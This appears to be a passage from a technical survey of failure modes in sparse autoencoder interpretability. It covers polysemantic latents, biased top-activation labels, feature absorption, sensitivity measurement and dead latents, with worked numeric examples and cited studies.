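Latents that represent a conjunction are hard to distinguish from latents that represent an ordinary narrow concept. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents from an SAE on the small open model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions are similar (a cosine of 0.74), and adding either one to the model's activations made the same next word more likely on most of the prompts tried. The SAE seems to have split a single direction for determiners by context. But "possessive determiner" is also an ordinary concept in grammar, and it would be a precise label for the second latent. "Determiners" would be a precise label too, but the latent would miss every "the".

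Apparent noise may also be a pattern that the reader has defined too narrowly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a latent that fires when the word "board" is about to repeat because it followed the current word earlier in the text. A simple rule for finding such places matched the strong activations, but many medium ones looked like false positives. Some of these were looser repetitions that the rule had missed. The paper offers two possible explanations for the rest. The dictionary had only about 16,000 latents, so concepts without their own latent may appear as combinations of others. Directions that are not at right angles also interfere with each other, as the three arrows did in the earlier example.

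### How strong activations hide the fault

The language model that labels a latent often isn't given the text that would show the latent is polysemantic. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as prompting a language model with a latent's top-activating examples. This leaves out most of the latent's activations, which are much weaker.

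Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus. The 100 strongest firings all concern topic A, but only 20% of the other 9,900 do. An explainer that receives 40 of the strongest excerpts will write "A", and the label will look faultless on any test that draws its positive examples from the same top 100. But the precision over all firings is

$$\frac{100 + 0.2 \times 9{,}900}{10{,}000} = \frac{2{,}080}{10{,}000} = 20.8\%.$$

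A user could set a threshold to ignore the weak firings. To see the drawback, suppose the corpus has 2,600 tokens about A, so the latent does not fire on 520 of them. Suppose also that A's share of the firings falls steadily as they get weaker.

| Firings kept | Of these, about A | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2,080 | 20.8% | 80.0% |
| Strongest 3,000 | 1,050 | 35.0% | 40.4% |
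| Strongest 1,000 | 550 | 55.0% | 21.2% |
| Strongest 100 | 100 | 100% | 3.8% |

At an activation threshold high enough to make the label reliably true, the latent misses 96% of the text about A. That may be fine for finding a few clear examples of A, but not for monitoring.

One defence of labels based on top activations is that strong firings affect the model's output more, so they are more important to label correctly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* uses this argument for the "board" latent, where true cases supplied most of the total activation. The argument is weaker in the example here. If the top 100 firings are on average fifty times as strong as the rest, weighting each firing by its strength raises the precision from 20.8% to only about 47%.

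This fault takes little work to find. If someone reads five firings chosen at random from the 10,000, the chance that all five concern A is about 1 in 2,600.

### Labels that change with the corpus

Researchers knew about this problem before they had SAE latents to label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of Google's early language model BERT. They searched about 625,000 sentences from four corpora for those that most strongly activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a Wikipedia-based question-answering corpus were historical statements that began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who used only one corpus would have given the neuron a confident label, but the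 label would have been different for each corpus.

To measure how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sets were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions in the activation space had patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 cases (82%). Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the space, where each corpus occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, whether or not the model uses that direction.

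The illusion should be weaker for SAE latents because a sparse latent can stay at zero throughout a corpus that lacks its concept, whereas a random direction always has ten top-activating examples. Polysemantic latents still have a simpler version of the problem. If a latent fires equally readily on A and B, and the labelling corpus has 95 cases of A for every 5 of B, the label "A" is 95% precise on that corpus. If the proportions are reversed in deployment, precision drops to 5%, even though the model, latent and label have not changed.

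Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) similarly uses The Pile, a large collection of varied datasets, and finds that each of its sets of top prompts came from at least two of them. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. A mixed corpus makes a second meaning more likely to appear in the excerpts, but if that meaning produces only weak activations, the excerpts given to the explainer must include some of those.

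### Searching for a second meaning

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to omit the additional meanings of polysemantic latents. They address the two faults separately. To expose labels that are too broad, they test them on close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. The label "sport" might perfectly separate a football latent's excerpts from random web pages, but it would wrongly predict activation on a page about tennis. This test can't reveal a second meaning if none of its excerpts contain one.

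For latents with several meanings, one paper replaces the single-sentence label with a structured label made up of components, and refines it over several rounds with a tree-based method. It reports that both changes improve the labels, and that negative examples closely resembling positive ones expose biases in existing methods.

A label with several parts shows the user that the latent has more than one meaning, but the latent still fires for all of them. Suppose another 6,000 of the 10,000 firings in the example concern topic B. The label "A or B" would be 80.8% precise, but if a monitor used this latent to detect A, only 20.8% of its alerts would be correct.

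Other researchers search for counterexamples rather than relying on those that appear in a corpus. SAGE, an agent built by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), proposes several explanations for each latent and designs experiments to test each one. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to latents that seem to represent reasoning because they fire more on reasoning text than on other text. They suspected that these latents respond to stable cues that accompany reasoning, since sparse training can favour such cues over the more varied content. They inserted tokens into other text to see which ones activated the latents, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. The search found inputs that contained no reasoning but still activated the latents. This tests claim 1 directly, and the test is demanding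 because the search isn't limited to text in the labelling corpus. It shows that false alarms are possible but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) introduces PRISM, a method that uses clustering to look for several meanings in a neuron or latent. For each one, PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation. It converts them into vectors that represent their meaning, sorts them into five clusters, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron or latent probably has one meaning. For a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM produced descriptions about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

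Kopf and colleagues tested descriptions on about 60 units in each of four models. Gemini wrote ten texts to fit each description. The score (AUC) is the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. The earlier labels in the table are OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL, while those for the other models also draw on a unit's effect on the output.

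| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Earlier single labels | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The top row overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five descriptions will usually beat a single description. When Kopf and colleagues assigned descriptions to the wrong neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of five still scored 0.65. The real descriptions scored 0.85, so they do contain information about the neurons. However, the average PRISM description was no better than OpenAI's single label.

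On SAE latents, PRISM did little better than chance. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than latents, but their scoring may account for part of the difference. Their formula counts a success only when the text written to fit the description has the higher activation, so a tie counts as a failure. Sparse latents are at exactly zero on most text, so ties are common, which could explain why the Gemma latents averaged 0.43, below random guessing. The descriptions of each Gemma latent were also more similar to one another than those for any other model. This would ordinarily suggest that each latent had one meaning, but it is weak evidence here because the descriptions predicted so little.

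Another test on GPT-2 XL supports the worry about weak activations. Descriptions written from the top quarter of the activation range scored 0.85, the same as those from the top 1%, but those from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, barely above the 0.65 for mismatched descriptions.

### A training defect or a price of compression

If polysemantic latents come from bad training, better SAEs should have fewer of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews several proposed causes of polysemanticity in neural networks. A network may have more concepts than dimensions, or it may represent the important concepts cleanly and mix the rest. Polysemanticity can also arise by accident, from noise or from a penalty that encourages sparsity, and engineers might hope to fix these accidental causes.

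Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that mixing can be the best solution to the problem an SAE is trained on. They treat the SAE as a form of compression with three quantities to keep low. The *rate* is the average number of active latents, and the *distortion* is the reconstruction error. To define the third, they assume a known set of true concept directions $v_\ell$ and measure how far each of the SAE's $m$ directions $\hat{v}_i$ is from its closest match:

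$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\right).$$

A direction that matches one concept adds nothing to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts adds 0.5.

Mixing two concepts in one latent can lower the average error, as an example with two latents and three concepts shows. Suppose 2% of tokens contain only an ingredient, 4% only a quantity, 10% both together, and 15% only a sport. All three concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. If each latent must represent one concept, the best choice is to leave out ingredients, the rarest at 12% of tokens, which gives an average error of 0.12. Suppose instead that one latent represents "ingredient plus quantity" and fires when both are present, while the other represents sport. This misses only the tokens with an ingredient or a quantity alone, so the error halves to 0.06. It also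 uses fewer active latents, 0.25 per token instead of 0.29. Mencattini and colleagues derive the general condition under which such a merge is better, which compares how often the concepts occur together with how often the merged latent would miss one of them.

A third latent would let the SAE represent every concept separately with no error, but then 0.41 latents would fire per token. Even with unlimited width, the standard loss from the first section still rewards merging. When an ingredient and a quantity occur together, two separate latents with activations of 1 have a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$.

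The model is highly simplified and assumes perpendicular concepts that are either present or absent. In the example, the merged latent fires only when both concepts are present. This makes it a conjunction in the terms used above, so the label "ingredient" would have full precision even though the latent is polysemantic under the formula. The theory therefore explains why an SAE would merge concepts that often appear together, but it explains much less about a latent that fires on two concepts that never appear together, which is the greater danger to claim 1.

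Mencattini and colleagues then used their theory to judge existing metrics. They reason that tightening the limits on rate and distortion should never reduce polysemanticity, so a metric that moves the wrong way is suspect. They compared the SAEBench scores of pairs of Gemma SAEs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion. A perfect metric would move the wrong way in none of the pairs, and a random one in half of them.

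| SAEBench metric | Wrong direction, TopK SAEs | Wrong direction, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score from a language model | 89% | 99% |
| Sparse probing (can a few latents identify a known concept?) | 35% | 71% |
| Splitting (do several latents share one concept?) | 44% | 41% |

Mencattini and colleagues examined nine metrics. The explanation score required the most compute and did worst on both kinds of SAE, so they infer that it may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity.

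The better-trained SAE may simply have clearer latents, which would also explain these numbers. The theory describes the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits, not any particular trained SAE. At a fixed width, fewer active latents normally mean more error, so when one SAE has both fewer active latents and less error than another, the two probably differ in something else, such as width or length of training. The scores are also noisy. Chanin's audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found two of the benchmark's metrics unfit for evaluating SAEs and the others noisier than researchers had assumed. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a high explanation score as proof of a single meaning, but it doesn't establish that simpler metrics measure polysemanticity well.

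Zhang and Wang test labels more directly. They want latents to serve as "atomic interpretable units", basic parts that each stand for one concept, and they object that existing tests treat all latents as equally important. They rank latents by *dominance*, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. They also replace yes-or-no scoring, which can pass an incomplete label when a latent rarely fires. For example, a latent might fire on both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of tokens in total. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have a 90% chance of containing neither, so a scorer given the label "Socrates" would correctly predict no activation and the label would pass. In their test, called DAME, the scorer reads the label and ranks three excerpts, one each with low, medium and high activation, by how strongly the latent fires on them. Random guessing would get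 the order right one time in six.

The DAME evaluation covered more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. The scorer got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and persisted when latents were matched by how often they fire. The explainer could also cause a poor ranking, so a separate test used 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts and needed no language model. In that test too, the dominant latents were less likely to fire within a single concept.

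The gap varied by SAE design. In BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per token, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, but this doesn't establish that better engineering can solve the problem. Zhang and Wang note that the gap may be absent because the default settings for these SAEs allowed more latents to fire. They also found that sparser SAEs concentrated activation in fewer latents in 17 of 18 comparisons on GPT-2 Small. Both observations fit the view that sparsity is partly why latents mix meanings.

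The two views are compatible if the defect lies in the training objective. An SAE can minimise its loss perfectly and still mix concepts. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that only different training data could reduce mixing without making the SAE less sparse or less accurate. But someone who needs precise labels may well accept a less sparse SAE, with more active latents. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the dominant latents of any SAE separately, since an average over the whole dictionary can hide faults in the latents that account for most of the activation.

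## Latents that stay silent when their label says they should fire

A latent can miss the thing its label names, staying at zero when that thing is present, which violates claim 2. A polysemantic latent makes the opposite error when it fires without that thing. Misses matter most to people who are reassured by a silent latent, such as the operator of a monitor or an auditor who reports no sign of a concept. Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms, because the usual evidence for a label doesn't include any.

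### What activating examples leave out

Explainers and human readers both judge a latent by the excerpts on which it fires. Suppose a latent fires on 60% of harmful requests and on nothing else. The label "harmful requests" fits every one of its excerpts, and reading more of them won't reveal that the latent misses the other 40%.

A detection test is little better at catching these misses. The excerpts on which the latent is silent are usually drawn at random from a corpus, so a miss can affect the score only if one of them contains the labelled concept. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, a set of 20 has about a 2% chance of including it. Measuring sensitivity requires text gathered because it contains the concept.

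### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues described *splitting*, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a general latent in a smaller one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". Both can have accurate labels, and someone who wants every token that starts with the letter can use both latents.

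If a "punctuation marks" latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, there may be no latent left for the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour.

In *absorption*, a general latent remains and seems to track its concept, but it does not fire on certain cases that a more specific latent has taken over. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes these gaps as systematic "blind spots". An accurate label would have to be "starts with S, except for 'short'", plus any other exceptions the SAE has learned. The explainer cannot identify these exceptions from activating excerpts.

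*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses sets to distinguish splitting from absorption. After a split, the narrower latents barely overlap and together cover about the same cases as the broad latent did. Under absorption, the general latent fails to fire on part of a narrower concept that it should include.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

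Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can lower an SAE's loss. Let $f_S$ and $f_{\text{short}}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, the directions that the model uses for "starts with S" and for the word "short". Ignoring everything else about the words, "sand" has the activation vector $f_S$, while "short" has $f_S + f_{\text{short}}$, because it also starts with S. The SAE has a general latent for "starts with S" and a specific latent for "short". A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of $f_S$ in "short" that the specific latent represents in place of the general one.

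| | Encoder row | Decoder column | Activation on "sand" | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_S - \delta f_{\text{short}}$ | $f_S$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Specific latent | $f_{\text{short}}$ | $f_{\text{short}} + \delta f_S$ | 0 | 1 |

The rebuilt vector for "short" is

$$(1-\delta) f_S + (f_{\text{short}} + \delta f_S) = f_S + f_{\text{short}},$$

which is correct for every value of $\delta$. Only the sparsity penalty changes. If a share $p$ of tokens are "short" and a share $q$ are other words that start with S, the average sum of the two activations is

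$$p(2 - \delta) + q.$$

This term falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent is silent on "short". This holds however rare the word is, because no other term in the loss increases with $\delta$.

The proof leaves out the length of the decoder columns, and absorption increases the length of the specific latent's column from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty for the Claude SAEs described earlier multiplies each activation by that length. With that formula, absorption still lowers the penalty on "short", but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

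Absorption lowers an SAE's sparsity penalty, but training might not find that solution. To check, Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on artificial data with four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent did not fire on inputs containing both. An SAE that limits the number of active latents rather than penalizing them also showed absorption, because using one latent instead of two lets another fire.

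In less tidy conditions, the general latent sometimes weakened instead of going silent. When the strength of the common feature varied, its latent fired at 0.22 in one case where both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the common feature appeared alone. When the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the corresponding activation was 0.67. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. A user who raises the activation threshold to remove false alarms will turn some of these weak firings into misses.

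*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the SAE represents a family such as fruit by its shared direction and drops the separate directions for apple, banana and pear. The label "fruit" can then be reliable, but the dictionary has no latent for apples, which is a failure of claim 3. Suppose $k$ members of the family are active and each differs from the shared direction by a part of size $\alpha$. Dropping those parts adds $k\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error but uses $k-1$ fewer active latents, so it lowers the total loss once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. The absorption of "short" has no such threshold, because it doesn't increase the reconstruction error.

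### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs by studying a token's first letter, because the correct answer is known for every token. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples, on the activations of Gemma 2 2B for 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. For each letter, they found the latent most similar to the probe. They did this for the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

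No SAE matched the probe. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low sensitivity, and those with many showed the reverse. Precision and sensitivity were best balanced at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but this varied between letters, so no single setting is right for a whole dictionary.

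Latent 6510 in layer 3 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its activating examples show no apparent connection to spelling.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether latent 1085 also carried the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. They then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. The drop was more than 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent.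 The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it, so the SAE had encoded the first letter of "short" in a latent with a different label.

To count such cases, they took tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. They recorded absorption if zeroing one other latent had by far the largest effect and that latent's direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token. The effect of width makes sense because a larger dictionary has room for more specific latents that can take over from a general one.

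This count is conservative because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17, because after that the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. However, a first letter is an unusually strict concept, since every occurrence of "short" starts with S. The experiments show that absorption is widespread for such concepts, but they don't measure how often it affects latents for concepts like deception, whose specific forms are harder to list and whose presence is often disputed.

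Kim and colleagues found two latents for words beginning with "sta", one of which fires only on "state". Each label matched its latent's excerpts, so checking one label at a time can't reveal this problem. An expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only when DECODE displayed the two latents together. A user who searched for words starting with "sta" would have found a convincing latent that doesn't fire on "state", one of the most common of those words.

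Kim and colleagues found few such pairs, but their search was probably too narrow to find most absorption. By default, DECODE shows only pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the relevant probe. These latents are unlikely to be much closer to the general latent, so DECODE would not have shown most of the pairs to an expert.

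### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Absorption is only one possible cause of a miss. Earlier work, including a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), measured misses from any cause by using written descriptions to filter existing datasets for relevant passages. If the latent does not fire on those passages, the problem may be in either the latent or the description.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by not using the description. They give GPT-4.1 mini 15 short excerpts on which a latent fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly, with the activating tokens marked. The model writes ten new texts that keep what the excerpts have in common and vary in the same ways. For example, if the excerpts mention watermelons in different settings, the new texts should too. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction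 of new texts on which it fires.

In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues attributed this to labels that were sometimes too general and imprecise. Their method therefore estimates sensitivity as if the label were perfect. Anyone relying on a label that is too broad should expect more misses than the estimate implies.

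They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 were suitable for testing, and most of these had high sensitivity. Of the tested latents, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. Eight fired on none of their new texts. Across all tested latents, the correlation between explanation score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a high score is weak evidence that a latent will fire on text that matches its label.

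GPT-4.1 mini might have missed the pattern in the excerpts. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare single texts with a latent's activating excerpts without knowing where the texts came from. The comparison covered only latents with scores of at least 0.9, and at least one of the annotators was an author of the paper.

| Text shown | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text on which the latent stayed silent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the excerpts |
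| Real text on which the latent fired | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| New text written for a different latent | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Only one of the 62 silent texts was rated "unrelated", so bad generated text is unlikely to explain most of the misses, although the sample is small. Some misses probably occurred because the word that should have activated the latent came too early in the text. About 30% of all generated texts had five or fewer tokens before that word, and these texts failed more often. Tian and colleagues suspect this problem in three of the eight latents that never fired.

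Average sensitivity in Gemma Scope SAEs fell from 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 to 0.85 to 0.87 at a width of 1 million, with each range covering SAEs with different numbers of active latents per token. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in SAEs with more active latents per token. Both patterns match those for absorption, but Tian and colleagues did not test what caused the misses in this experiment.

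These averages exclude many latents. To enter the test, a latent had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its own excerpts after Tian and colleagues cut them to about 21 tokens. They added this rule because a latent that needs a longer context would fail on short new texts for that reason alone. This second rule excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million, so the results for the widest SAEs describe about a fifth of the latents with enough excerpts.

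Excluding those latents raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98 in 112 smaller SAEs from SAEBench. Tian and colleagues report that wider SAEs had lower sensitivity in all seven designs in this group. But their averages for the Gemma SAEs drop clearly only before the exclusion, from 0.92 with 4,000 latents to between 0.78 and 0.89 with 65,000. After it, the averages are around 0.98 at every width. In the Gemma SAEs, at least, most of the decline with width comes from latents that don't respond reliably to short excerpts.

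The evidence is fairly reassuring for common latents that depend on a few nearby words, since most of them fire on most new examples of their concept. There is little evidence on whether rare latents, or those that need a long context, do the same. A safety monitor might need a latent for a plan that unfolds over a whole conversation, and such a latent could easily be both rare and dependent on a long context.

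### Latents that drop out when a phrase changes

A latent that fires reliably on a concept in familiar settings may stop firing when the surrounding wording changes. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They gave a model a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and recorded every latent that fired on the noun. They then added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow", and checked which of the original latents still fired. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if each latent represented a separate property, adding the adjective should make more latents fire without stopping any of the original ones.

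Across 200 nouns, adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the latents that had fired on the noun alone. The share rose with each added adjective and was often higher in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAEs can do better, since wide ones trained on artificial data with known features mostly kept the original latents active when a second feature was added.

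In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. The information had been available there, but the later layer's SAE no longer showed it on the noun. About 80% of these previously active latents had values close to zero at the noun before the final cut-off, so the new phrase had mostly weakened them without pushing them strongly negative.

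Bolik and colleagues doubt that the main explanation is absorption, where, for example, a latent for "yellow shovel" takes over from one for "shovel". Their reason is that Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is meant to reduce absorption, showed similar losses. They also doubt that interference between directions can account for the size of the effect.

The 20 to 60% figure counts every latent that fired on the noun, so it is not a miss rate for labelled concepts. Some of those latents may have responded to something that really did change. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should go silent when an adjective comes between them. The lost latents also had slightly lower explanation scores than those that stayed active. The experiment would be a better test of claim 2 if it followed only latents with a label for the noun itself. The existing result is still a good reason to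 test a latent on varied phrasings.

### Silence as evidence, and combining latents

How much a silent latent tells a user depends on its sensitivity $s$, the share $p$ of inputs that contain the concept, and the share $q$ of other inputs on which it fires. The probability that the concept is present despite the silence is

$$P(\text{thing} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

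Suppose that 1% of inputs contain the concept and the latent never fires on the others. If the latent's sensitivity is 0.9, silence lowers the probability that the concept is present from 1% to 0.1%. If its sensitivity is 0.2, the probability falls only to 0.8%, so the user has learned almost nothing.

The formula works for a typical input, but absorption makes the misses systematic. Latent 6510 missed the word "short" rather than a random share of S words, so testing it on a thousand more sentences with "short" would add little. A latent with an average sensitivity of 95% can therefore have a sensitivity of zero for one form of the concept. If that form is common in deployment, the test average won't predict how often the latent misses the concept. The model may also have and use the information when the latent doesn't fire, as it did with the first letter of "short".

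Raising an alarm when any of several related latents fires can catch some of the cases that a single latent misses. Two latents that each have a sensitivity of 70% together catch 91% of cases if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same cases. Either way, the false alarms of both latents add up. Tian and colleagues suggest groups of latents as a subject for future work, and their method could test a group in the same way as a single latent.

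A group of latents works well for splitting. In the SAE with separate latents for "l" and "L", using two latents instead of one raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. Absorption is harder to repair. Chanin and colleagues counted it only on tokens where every latent in such a group was silent, so the group can't detect those cases. Adding latent 1085 would recover "short" without causing false alarms, but each absorbed word may need its own latent. Searching for letter labels wouldn't find these latents, since the accurate label for latent 1085 is "short". Chanin and colleagues found it by comparison with a probe they had trained on labelled examples. The probe outperformed the letter latents in every SAE they tested, so anyone who has one could use it as the detector.

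## Dead, rare and always-on latents, and what no latent covers

A concept can also lack a working latent. This violates claim 3, that the dictionary has a live latent for every concept that matters, and checking a label more carefully won't reveal the missing latent. A dictionary of a million latents may contain far fewer usable ones, because some never fire, others fire too rarely to be labeled well, and a few fire so often that a short label means little. Every SAE also leaves part of the activation uncaptured by any latent.

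### When a latent counts as dead

A latent is *dead* if it does not fire on any token in a stated sample. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted the same window for their SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4.

A latent that is dead in one sample can fire in another, so the share of dead latents means little without the corpus, the sample length and the training checkpoint. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a paper on medical search, counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries. Such a latent might still fire on other medical text. In tests on synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that some "dead" latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to be caught in the window it used to check for firing. The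 share also changes during training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) tracked the share of live latents and found that sparser SAEs took much longer to recover their dead ones, and some never recovered them all.

### How latents die and how training revives them

If a latent's encoder score is negative on every input, the ReLU always outputs zero. Small changes to the latent's encoder weights then don't affect the loss, so those weights receive no gradient and training can't improve them. In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, a latent with a positive score can also die because it never ranks among the top $k$.

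Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training starts. Suppose one number in the activation vector is near 1,000 on every token, while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that number starts with −10 and never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts with +10 and fires on everything. If $\gamma$ is the length of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it, the predicted share of latents that the ReLU silences at the start is

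$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. At $\gamma = 1$ this gives about one latent in 100,000, and at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it gives 39%. Subtracting the average activation first removes this cause. The problem is worst in protein and vision models. For every language model they tried, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents.

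The usual remedy is an *auxiliary loss*, which gives dead latents a gradient by having them reconstruct the error that the live ones leave behind (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026). If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is that error and $\hat{e}$ is its reconstruction from the dead latents with the highest encoder scores, training adds a small multiple of $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the main loss. *Resampling* changes the dead latents' weights directly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) picks a random input for each dead latent, computes what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and points the latent's weights in that direction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the worst-reconstructed input in the batch instead.

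*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that SAEs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, had 61 to 83% dead latents without the auxiliary loss and almost none with it. But a revived latent may not have a clear meaning, because the auxiliary loss rewards only better reconstruction.

### How much of a dictionary is alive

The 2024 figures show how far a dictionary's width can overstate its usable size.

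| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary has half as many latents as the largest Claude dictionary but more live ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the auxiliary loss and to starting each latent with matching encoder and decoder weights. Without any countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

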